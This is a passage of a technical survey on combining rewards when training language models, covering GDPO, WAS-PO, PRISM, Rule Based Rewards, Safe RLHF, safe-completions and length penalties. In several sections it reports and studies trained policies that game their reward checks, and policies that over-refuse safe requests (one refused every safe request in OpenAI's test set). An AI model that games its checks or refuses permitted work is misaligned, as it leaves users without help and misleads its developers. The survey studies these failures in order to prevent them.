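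Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, identified another problem with sums. If two responses are each scored on two pass/fail checks, each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. Totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all standardise to (−0.71, 0.71). The paper uses the sample standard deviation; the population version gives −1 and 1, which changes only the scale. A response that passes both checks when the other passes neither therefore gets no stronger a training signal than one that passes just one more check than the other.

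Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), comes from the chip company NVIDIA. It standardises each check within the group before adding them:

$$S_i = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here r_{k,i} is the score of response i on check k, and w_k is the check's weight. GDPO then subtracts the mean of S over the whole batch of prompts and divides by its standard deviation, so that adding checks does not enlarge the update. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

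Before the batch step, (0, 2) now becomes (−1.41, 1.41), while (0, 1) and (1, 2) both remain (−0.71, 0.71) because the responses in each pair differ on one check. The responses within each group were already in the right order, so the improvement is in how much each group counts relative to the others. Omitting the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes a one-check difference from a two-check difference, giving (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1), but Liu and colleagues count fewer distinct sets of advantages with that method as groups grow or checks are added.

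Suppose that two of three responses pass only the first check and the third passes only the second, so that all three have a total of 1. With equal weights, GDPO gives every response an advantage of 0, because each passes one check exactly when it fails the other, and its two standardised scores cancel. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages, which is also an overstatement.

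Nor does GDPO repair a badly chosen combination. Applied with equal weights to the four responses about medicines, it gives a worse result than the plain sum:

| Response | Sum, then GRPO | GDPO before the batch step | Gated score, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right but long | +1.41 | +0.38 | +1.09 |
| B: wrong | 0 | +0.38 | −0.88 |
| C: right, wrong format | −1.41 | −1.15 | +0.90 |
| D: right but dangerous | 0 | +0.38 | −1.11 |

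The best response now ties with the wrong one and the dangerous one because standardising stretches the length scores, which range only from 0.4 to 1, to the same spread as the pass/fail scores. A loses 1.35 for its length, nearly as much as the 1.73 that B loses for being wrong. GDPO works here if the developer keeps the gates and standardises the three parts of the gated score separately, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The results are 0.96 for A, 0.83 for C, −0.80 for B and −1.00 for D.

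Standardising each check separately also gives more weight to a check that responses rarely fail. If one response in a group of 16 fails the safety check, its standardised safety score is −3.87, while each of the others gets +0.26. If half of them fail, the failing responses get −1 and the rest get +1. A large penalty for a rare failure is useful if the failure is real, but it does more harm if the check is wrong.

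### GDPO in experiments

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. They trained two small Qwen models for 100 steps and averaged the results of five runs.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without division by std | 29.3% | 0% |
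| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better with both models, but the cause is uncertain. In the plain sum, the correctness score has six times the range of the format score, and standardising removes that difference. The improvement could therefore come from a better balance between the checks rather than from the finer advantages that Liu and colleagues emphasise. Comparing GDPO with a plain sum of scores with matching ranges would help separate these explanations.

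For mathematics, one reward was for correct answers and another was for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME, where the length limit was hardest to meet.

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
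| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Models trained with GDPO lost less accuracy than those trained with GRPO, but with both methods every model became less accurate than before training. The length check was easier to satisfy than the correctness check. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly full marks for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness score fell. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO, and with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. On the four other mathematics tests, the differences were smaller. GRPO was slightly more accurate in several cases, such as DeepSeek-R1-7B on MATH (94.1% against 93.9%), so the claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is too strong.

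In programming, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on the share of tests passed and on a length check that paid only when a program passed all its tests. In a second pair of runs, they added a check that the code ran without errors. Averaged over four sets of problems, the results were:

| Checks | Method | Tests passed | Too long | Code with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, length | GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
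| | GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Tests, length, errors | GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| | GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two checks, GDPO's programs passed a larger share of tests than the other method's. With three, both methods' programs passed the same share, but GDPO's were shorter and had fewer errors. Adding the error check to GDPO reduced errors by about a third but lowered the share of tests passed by 1.4 points, so even a check that seems to support the main goal can weaken training toward it.

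Other groups' results are mixed. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, GDPO scored 36.4% on the strict measure of tool calling, compared with 27.8% for the plain sum. On the science questions, it clearly beat the sum with one model, but its overall scores with the two Qwen models were 63.3 and 68.0, compared with 63.2 and 68.7 for the sum. Their comparison may understate GDPO's performance because the formula they give for it rescales the total within each group instead of across the batch, which would again remove the difference between (0, 1) and (0, 2).

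Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on tool calls, scoring both accuracy and format from 0 to 1. On new prompts, the average accuracy score was 0.479 with GRPO and 0.474 with GDPO. When they added a length check, GRPO's results became erratic and averaged 0.397, compared with 0.446 for GDPO. With a fourth check, both methods averaged about 0.52. GDPO's advantage in the original tool-calling experiment may therefore depend partly on the unequal ranges of the scores.

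Standardising each check separately can't make up for flaws in the checks. A model can become more confident and give more consistent answers without being right. Joarder and colleagues found that separate standardising improved results, but the policy still degenerated after about 240 steps unless they added a penalty on large changes to certain tokens.

### Lower weights or a gate

If a policy optimises an easy check instead of a hard one, an obvious remedy is to reduce the easy check's weight. Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 and keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a gate, which rewarded a short response only if its answer was correct. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. Before training, the model was 68.0% accurate and exceeded the length limit in 54.2% of its responses.

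| Length check | Weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO too long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| | 0.5 | 68.7% | 0.9% | 68.6% | 0.5% |
| | 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
| Gated on correctness | 1 | 68.3% | 10.7% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| | 0.5 | 70.4% | 17.1% | 70.8% | 12.3% |
| | 0.25 | 70.6% | 20.2% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

Halving the length reward's weight made almost no difference. With GRPO, one reason is that standardising the rewards cancels the weight when they differ only because of length. If all four answers in a group are wrong and two are short enough, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether the weight is 0.25 or 1. Standardising may also have magnified the small length rewards in Pradipta's experiment.

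GDPO doesn't cancel the weight in this way, because it does its final rescaling across the batch. But a weaker incentive still favours short responses, and the policy can follow it until nearly every response is within the limit.

With the gate, a group of wrong answers all score 0 whatever their length. At equal weights, adding the gate raised GDPO's accuracy by 1.6 points, and on the AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%. Lowering the weight also had a steadier effect with the gate. At a weight of 0.25, GRPO reached 70.6% with the gate, 1.8 points more than without it, so Liu and colleagues' claim that GRPO failed to turn the gate into meaningful gains in accuracy is true only at equal weights.

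The gate also increased the share of AIME responses over the length limit, from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO at equal weights and from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO. This is predictable, since with a gate, length no longer lowers a wrong answer's score. A developer who mainly wants to save computing time might prefer the length check without a gate.

Another option is to leave out groups in which every answer fails the hard check. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models that can write several tokens at once, and scored them for correctness and speed. When every answer in a group was wrong, only the speed score could separate them, which often led to reward hacking. Hu and colleagues therefore kept a prompt only if at least one answer was correct and the answers differed enough in speed. Without this filter, training eventually collapsed. Like DAPO's dynamic sampling,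 the filter requires extra samples, especially when the policy is rarely right.

### Checks that rise and fall together

Gates have a side effect on the weights of the checks they connect. If format earns points only when the answer is correct, the two scores tend to rise and fall together, and adding them counts their shared variation twice. Suppose that a developer standardises accuracy and format and gives them weights a and b. If their correlation is ρ, the covariance of the total with each check is

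$$\text{accuracy: } a + b\rho \qquad\qquad \text{format: } b + a\rho$$

If accuracy and format scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a developer adds them with weights of 1 and 0.3, the total has a covariance of 1.24 with accuracy and 1.10 with format. The total therefore follows format almost as closely as accuracy, although the developer gave format less than a third of the weight.

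Olaleye and colleagues measured the effect in their tool-calling runs, where format, length and structure added no reward unless the accuracy score was above 0. With each check standardised across the batch, they calculated that variation shared by the checks accounted for 34% of the variance of a weighted sum with two checks, 49% with three and 57% with four.

Whether correlation between checks needs correcting depends on what the weights mean. If each weight is the value of one point on the original check, correlation is harmless, because a response that passes two checks should receive both amounts. GRPO's sum uses weights this way. GDPO does not, because it divides each weight by the check's standard deviation on that prompt, whether or not the checks are correlated. Olaleye and colleagues instead treat each weight as applying only to the part of a check that is independent of the others.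 Under that interpretation, a weight of 0.3 on length should not increase just because correct answers also tend to have a suitable length.

Their method, Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization (WAS-PO), removes the shared variation before adding the scores. It standardises each check across the batch and then whitens the results, which means transforming them into uncorrelated quantities that stay as close as possible to the original checks. For two checks, with a at least as large as b, the weights that it ends up applying to the standardised scores depend on two quantities:

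$$s = \frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d = \frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

The heavier check gets a weight of s + d and the lighter one a weight of s − d. If a is larger than b, d grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, so the lighter check's weight eventually becomes negative. This happens when d exceeds s. Squaring both gives (a−b)²(1+ρ) > (a+b)²(1−ρ), which simplifies to

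$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

If correctness has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.3, the format weight becomes negative when the correlation between the two checks exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights become 2.94 and −2.01, so a correct answer in the wrong format earns more than a correct answer in the right format. With equal weights, neither weight becomes negative at any correlation.

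Olaleye and colleagues saw this reversal when they trained the same model on school mathematics problems. A response earned format points only when its answer was correct, and most correct answers were already in the right format, so the correlation started at about 0.98. With WAS-PO, the format score fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. With GDPO, both scores reached 0.86. The policy could drop the format without losing accuracy because the checker also accepted the last number in a response as its answer.

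On tool calls, WAS-PO had a higher average training score than GDPO in every run with three or four checks, by 3.8% and 3.9%. These gains did not carry over to new prompts. With three checks, WAS-PO's accuracy on new prompts was 0.438 and GDPO's was 0.446, a difference that could be due to chance. With four checks, WAS-PO's was about 0.49 against GDPO's 0.52, in only two runs. WAS-PO also replaces GDPO's comparison within each group with one across the batch, and this change was not tested separately from the whitening in any run with three or four checks. Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend the method for improving accuracy on new prompts.

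Their experiments do help explain how GDPO can waste training on trivial differences. When all the responses to a prompt passed the accuracy gate, their format scores were the same and their length scores could vary only between 0.61 and about 0.76. GDPO scaled those small differences up to full size, as it did with the lengths of the four responses about medicines.

A simpler remedy for near-duplicate checks is to merge them. Olaleye and colleagues suggest logging the scores for a few dozen steps before training to see which ones rise and fall together, although they haven't tested this screening. They also advise against whitening a safety score if its final weight could become negative, because training could then make the policy less safe even if the safety check is accurate.

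### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang and colleagues avoid combining the scores during training. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate "positive" policy for each check and one "negative" policy that learns the kinds of response that fail on any check. It combines them when the model writes. At each token, every policy gives each possible next token a logit, a number that determines its probability, and PRISM calculates

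$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Here z_k⁺ is the logit from the positive policy for check k, z⁻ is the logit from the negative policy, and α_k and γ are their weights. Suppose the correctness policy gives two possible tokens logits of 2 and 0, the format policy gives them 0 and 1, and the negative policy gives them 0 and 2. With weights of 0.6 for correctness, 0.5 for format and 0.1 for the negative policy, the combined logits are 1.2 and 0.3, so the first token has a probability of 71%. The developer can change the first two weights to 0.3 and 0.8 without further training, which gives both tokens a logit of 0.6 and a probability of 50%.

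In practice, the policies share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix, a set of numbers that the network reads along with the prompt. Updates from the negative policy change only its own prefix, so the shared network doesn't learn from the failures. With three checks, a response took only slightly longer, 2.12 seconds instead of 2.01, because the hardware runs all the branches at once. The amount of computation still grows with the number of branches.

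PRISM is closer to a weighted sum than its title suggests. Liang and colleagues derive it from an objective that adds the checks with weights α_k, then subtracts the usual KL penalty and a penalty for failing any check. The best policy for that objective is the same whether the developer combines the scores or the policies. PRISM mixes the policies token by token, which only approximates mixing their probabilities for whole responses. Its practical advantages are that each positive policy trains on its own check and that the developer can adjust the weights afterwards.

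On the science questions, PRISM had the highest overall score with all three models. Its lead over the next best method was 17.8 points with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B but only 0.6 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The reported lead of 8.0 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct seems to come from an arithmetic error. One of PRISM's averages is given as 58.45, but its three components average 47.62. Correcting this reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

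Results on other tasks were closer. In tool calling, PRISM scored 53.5% on the benchmark's usual measure, compared with 52.1% for GDPO, but on the strict measure it scored 36.2%, compared with 36.4% for GDPO. Removing the negative policy lowered PRISM's strict score to 34.8%, so the negative policy seems to help. PRISM also scored highest for helpfulness and harmlessness, but those scores apparently came from the same reward models used to train it. All the experiments used models with at most 3 billion parameters and combined no more than three checks.

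Even with adjustable weights, the developer has to decide how much each check should count. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a user asks to buy two cinema tickets. The model calls the purchasing tool with the right details when most of the weight is on correctness, but when most of it is on format, the model writes a well-formatted request to a tool that looks up the film's times instead.

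## Safety checks and length checks

A policy can pass most safety checks by refusing every request, and it can meet any length limit by writing nothing. Both checks therefore need a second score that drops when a response does too little. The weight on that score determines how much help or accuracy the policy gives up to pass the checks.

### When refusing pays

Suppose that a policy can't be sure whether a full answer to a request would break the safety rules. The chance of a violation is q. A safe answer earns h, a violation costs c and a refusal earns 0. On average, a full answer earns

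$$(1-q)\,h - q\,c$$

so refusing is the better choice when

$$q > \frac{h}{h+c}$$

If safety is the only check, a safe answer earns no more than a refusal, so the policy does best by refusing whenever there is any risk. If a safe answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0 and a violation loses 1, the policy should refuse when the risk of a violation exceeds 50%. Raising the penalty to 99 lowers that threshold to 1%, so the policy refuses many requests that are almost certainly harmless, which researchers call over-refusal. A policy can exploit a safety check in this way even if the check makes no errors, because a refusal really is safe.

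Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an extreme case at OpenAI, where a policy refused every safe request in the test set and had a perfect safety score. The researchers had trained its reward model on annotators' ratings of four responses to each safety-related prompt, together with a much larger set of helpfulness comparisons. Only a third of the safe requests in the data came with a refusal that annotators had marked down, so the training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers, although the safety ratings made up just 1% of its training data. Mu and colleagues fixed the data by adding a low-ranked refusal to every safe request.

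### Rule Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues' method, Rule Based Rewards, puts the safety rules directly into the reward function. In the experiment, the rules required a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal (for people at risk of self-harm) or a full answer, depending on the request. They broke these rules down into propositions, which are simple true-or-false statements about a response. One is that the response contains a short apology, and another is that it criticises the user.

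A judge answers yes or no to each proposition, and the probability that it gives to "yes" becomes a number φ between 0 and 1. Combining propositions also gives the probability that a response belongs to each of five classes, which range from ideal to containing forbidden content. The reward function multiplies all these numbers by weights and adds them to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

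$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i$$

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the policy should refuse, they might generate a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The rules put these responses in order. For each pair in which response a should beat response b, the loss is

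$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big)$$

The loss is zero only when the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a forbidden answer 2.0 and a perfect refusal 0.5, so the loss starts at 2.5. The judge estimates the probability of forbidden content at 0.90 for the answer and 0.05 for the refusal. If this is the only proposition, a weight of −2.94 is just enough to bring the loss to zero. The answer then scores −0.65 and the refusal 0.35.

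The weights depend on the scores of the particular helpfulness model, so a developer who replaces that model should fit them again. Refitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each kind of response are enough. Setting up the judge takes more care. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand to refine its instructions. Its accuracy on the propositions ranged from 44% with the smallest model they tried to 94% with the largest. Policies trained with smaller judges were about as safe but refused more safe requests.

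The main experiment compared three reward functions. Researchers from OpenAI, who didn't know which model had written which response, labelled responses to 283 safe requests and 70 that called for a refusal. A separate test used Meta's Llama Guard 2 to check for unsafe answers to 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

| Reward function | Unsafe answers, human evaluation | Needless refusals, human evaluation | Unsafe answers, WildChat |
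|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% |
| With human safety ratings | 0% | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| With rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

The rules removed most of the unsafe answers and added few needless refusals, while the human ratings (after the repair) removed nearly all the unsafe answers but added many more needless refusals. Mu and colleagues combine safety and willingness to answer in an F1 score, which is 97.1 for the rules, 95.8 for helpfulness alone and 91.7 for the human ratings. Because this measure counts both kinds of failure equally, a model with no safety training scores higher than one that gave no unsafe answers. Anyone who considers a percentage point of unsafe answers more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of needless refusals would choose the human ratings over the rules.

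The rules do seem to improve the trade-off itself, though. In tests with a smaller policy, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand and multiplied them by ten. This made the policy about as safe as the one trained on human ratings, with far fewer needless refusals. Training on a higher proportion of harmful to safe requests made the policy safer but more prone to needless refusals. Mu and colleagues say the method suits behaviour that developers can split into explicit rules, and warn that it would be harder to apply to something like essay quality.

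### Harm as a constraint

With Rule Based Rewards, the weights stay fixed during training. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead sets a limit on harm and lets the weight on safety change until the policy meets that limit. Annotators compared responses for helpfulness and for harm separately, which also made their labels more consistent. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

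Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R on the first set of comparisons and a cost model C on the second. Comparisons alone would leave the zero point of the cost undefined, so they also trained the cost model on labels that marked each response as safe or harmful. Positive costs then mean harmful and negative costs mean safe. Training aims to

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

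where d is a margin chosen by the developer. In practice, the policy maximises R − λC, and a separate rule adjusts the multiplier λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, gives the rule as

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

Here J_C is the recent average cost, including the margin, and α is the step size. With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, an average cost of 2 raises λ to 1.22, and an average cost of −2 lowers it to 0.82. *Safe RLHF-V* also divides the training signal by 1 + λ, so a higher multiplier gives safety more weight without making the whole update larger.

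The falling multiplier counters over-refusal. Once the average cost is below the limit, further refusals add less and less to the reward, and the policy gains more by being helpful. Dai and colleagues saw this in the third round of training, when the policy was already safe enough and mostly stayed at that level of safety.

The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful responses to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts, which fell to 2.45% after three rounds. Based on human evaluators' ratings, the final model would beat Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. But we can't attribute all of this improvement to the adaptive multiplier, because each round also added new preference data, and from the second round researchers attacked the model to find prompts it handled badly.

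A fairer test compared the first round with training on R − νC for seven fixed weights ν between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF when judged by GPT-4. In theory, fixing ν at the value where λ settles gives the same best policy. Safe RLHF's lead must therefore come from how the weight changed during training, or from the right value not being among the seven tested. Either way, a developer using Safe RLHF doesn't have to search over weights but must choose a limit on harm.

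The limit applies only to the average cost. If nine responses each have a cost of −2 and a tenth has a cost of 9, the average is −0.9, which satisfies a limit of 0 despite the very harmful response. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to meet the limit but found that too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning. Later methods try to strengthen the guarantee. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires the policy to meet the limit with high confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. The paper's method, LARA, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

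### Rewarding safe partial help

A reward that treats refusal as the only safe response to a risky request gives the policy no credit for the harmless part of an answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure in o3, a model OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. When a user asked for the technical details of firing a pyrotechnic device, o3 answered in full, but it refused when the user asked for the same information in blunter words. The model had learned to judge the apparent intent of the request, which matters less than what the answer would allow someone to do.

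Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the content of the response. One reward model gives it a safety score s from 0 to 1, with intermediate values for minor violations, and another gives it a helpfulness score h from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \times s$$

A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining why it can't and offering useful alternatives. For a risky technical question, the scores might look like this:

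| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer with some borderline details | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| General overview without operational details | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A bare refusal gets no more reward than the complete instructions, so a product with no credit for indirect help would not train the policy to refuse. With that credit, an overview or an explained refusal gets a higher reward than dangerous instructions. The scores still need careful calibration, because if the borderline answer had a safety score of 0.8, its reward would be 0.72, higher than the overview's.

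Uncertainty about the rules creates a similar problem. Suppose a complete answer earns 1 if it is safe and 0 if it breaks the rules, and the best safe alternative earns 0.7. The policy then gains from choosing the alternative only when the risk of a violation exceeds 30%. Raising the alternative's reward to 0.9 would lower this threshold to 10%. Subtracting points for serious violations would also lower it.

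Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and sampled four responses to each. The version trained with the new method was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on plainly harmless or malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, but Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably minor. Its safe responses to malicious requests scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

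Part of that last gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with concrete alternatives up to 3 points, so a model trained to offer alternatives was bound to do better. The results from human reviewers are more convincing, because the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's rules and used their own judgment. On prompts about illegal behaviour, they considered 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%.

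GPT-5 also outperformed o3, and its failures were less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

Other developers have moved in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic reported training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to favour responses that follow its rules and are also more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. The paper's own method keeps the decision to refuse and changes only the wording of the response. OpenAI still requires a plain refusal when a user states a clear intention to cause harm.

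### Why reward models favour long answers

A reward model trained on human preferences often rewards extra length that adds nothing to the quality of an answer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this with three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical questions and answers, and RLCD contains conversations with artificially generated preferences. Singhal and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on each, then repeated the training with a reward that depended only on length:

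$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This score is highest when the response has exactly L tokens. If the target L is 156, a response of 78 tokens earns 0.5 regardless of its content. For the win rates below, language models that imitate human annotators compared responses with those of the starting policy.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
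| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length score | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues isolated the effect of length by comparing responses of similar length from before and after training. In this comparison, almost all of the gain in reward on WebGPT disappeared. The length score also did about as well as the reward model on all three datasets.

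Judges' preference for long answers can't fully explain these win rates. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting policy gave answers that averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of 48%. The policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens but had a win rate of 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and led the policy to add useful detail. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

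The preference data were only mildly biased towards length, with the longer response winning 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. However, the reward models learned little from most pairs, and their few confident predictions tended to favour the longer response even when annotators had preferred the shorter one. Length is easy to detect, so a small bias in the data can have a large effect on the scores.

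Balancing the data so that long and short responses were preferred equally often removed the correlation between score and length on WebGPT and Stack but barely reduced it on RLCD. It also lowered the reward models' accuracy by 7 to 9 points. Even so, the policy trained with the balanced Stack reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting policy and beat the policy trained with the ordinary reward model in 57% of comparisons.

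Subtracting points for length was less successful. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average length from 94 tokens to 72, but the resulting policy won only 44% of its comparisons with the policy trained without it.

### Removing length from the reward model

*ODIN* (2024), a paper from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, tries to remove the bias while the reward model is learning. The model produces two scores for each response, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Their sum has to predict which response people preferred, as in ordinary training. An additional loss pushes the two scores apart:

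$$\mathcal{L} = \big|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})\big| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score has no correlation with length. A further term keeps the weights that produce the two scores at right angles, so that the scores draw on different features of the response. After training, the developer discards the length score and uses only the quality score as the reward.

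ODIN works because the length score can account for preferences that depend on length, so the quality score doesn't have to. In tests on the OpenAssistant preference data, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 and eight college students judged policies trained with ODIN to be better than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty when the policies' responses had similar average lengths.

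The correlation overstates how completely ODIN removes the length bias. Its quality score matched people's preferences in 82.4% of pairs where they preferred the longer response, but in only 45.4% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that ODIN scored the longer response higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. One possible reason is that the loss measures correlation across responses to many prompts. A score can be uncorrelated with length over the whole batch and still favour the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

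### The price of a token

When a program checks the final answer, the score itself doesn't favour long responses, but reasoning models may still write thousands of tokens to find the answer. Developers who want to save computing time can charge for each token:

$$r = \text{correct} - \lambda \times \text{length}$$

Suppose that a policy solves a problem 70% of the time with 800 tokens of reasoning and 55% of the time with 200. Cutting the reasoning loses 0.15 in expected accuracy and saves 600 tokens, so the break-even price is

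$$\lambda = \frac{0.70 - 0.55}{800 - 200} = 0.00025$$

| Price per token | Average reward, 800 tokens | Average reward, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 0.00025 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.0005 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

When the length penalty is above the break-even point, the policy gets a higher reward by reasoning less, despite making more mistakes. A developer who watches only the reward will see it rise while accuracy falls, even though the penalty is implemented correctly.

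Hard problems often have a much lower break-even penalty per token because they need more tokens. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem 40% of the time with 8,000 tokens and 16% of the time with 2,000. Longer reasoning raises the success rate by 24 percentage points, more than in the first example, but the break-even penalty is only 0.00004. At a penalty of 0.0001, which was safe for the first problem, the long attempt scores −0.40 on average and the short one −0.04. An empty response scores 0, so the policy gets the most reward by not attempting the problem.

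Applying the penalty only to correct responses prevents this, since an empty response and a wrong answer both earn 0. It also raises the break-even penalty rate to about 0.00033 on the first problem and 0.00008 on the hard one. At a rate of 0.0001, the policy would still gain by cutting its reasoning on the hard problem.

A soft limit leaves most responses unaffected. DAPO, the algorithm that discards tied groups, also uses this kind of penalty. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes it as a gradual reduction in reward for responses over a maximum length, in place of a hard cut-off. If a correct answer starts with a reward of 1 and loses 0.1 for every 100 tokens beyond 4,000, it earns 0.7 at 4,300 tokens. A hard cut-off would give it 0, the same as a wrong answer, and would treat an answer one token over the limit the same as one thousands of tokens over. Below the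 limit, length does not affect the reward, so the policy has no incentive to sacrifice accuracy for brevity. The penalty also does nothing to shorten those responses, so it mainly controls extreme cases.

A group-relative penalty depends on how a response's length compares with the others in its group. It might subtract nothing from the reward of the shortest response and 0.2 from that of the longest, with the rest in proportion. If the groups for the two problems contain responses of the lengths above, this penalty favours the shorter attempt on the first problem, where extra reasoning adds only 0.15 to accuracy, and the longer attempt on the hard problem, where it adds 0.24. The penalty therefore adjusts to the number of tokens a problem needs. But it subtracts the full 0.2 even if the longest response exceeds the shortest by only ten tokens, and because there is always a longest response,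 training keeps pushing the model to shorten its responses however short they already are.

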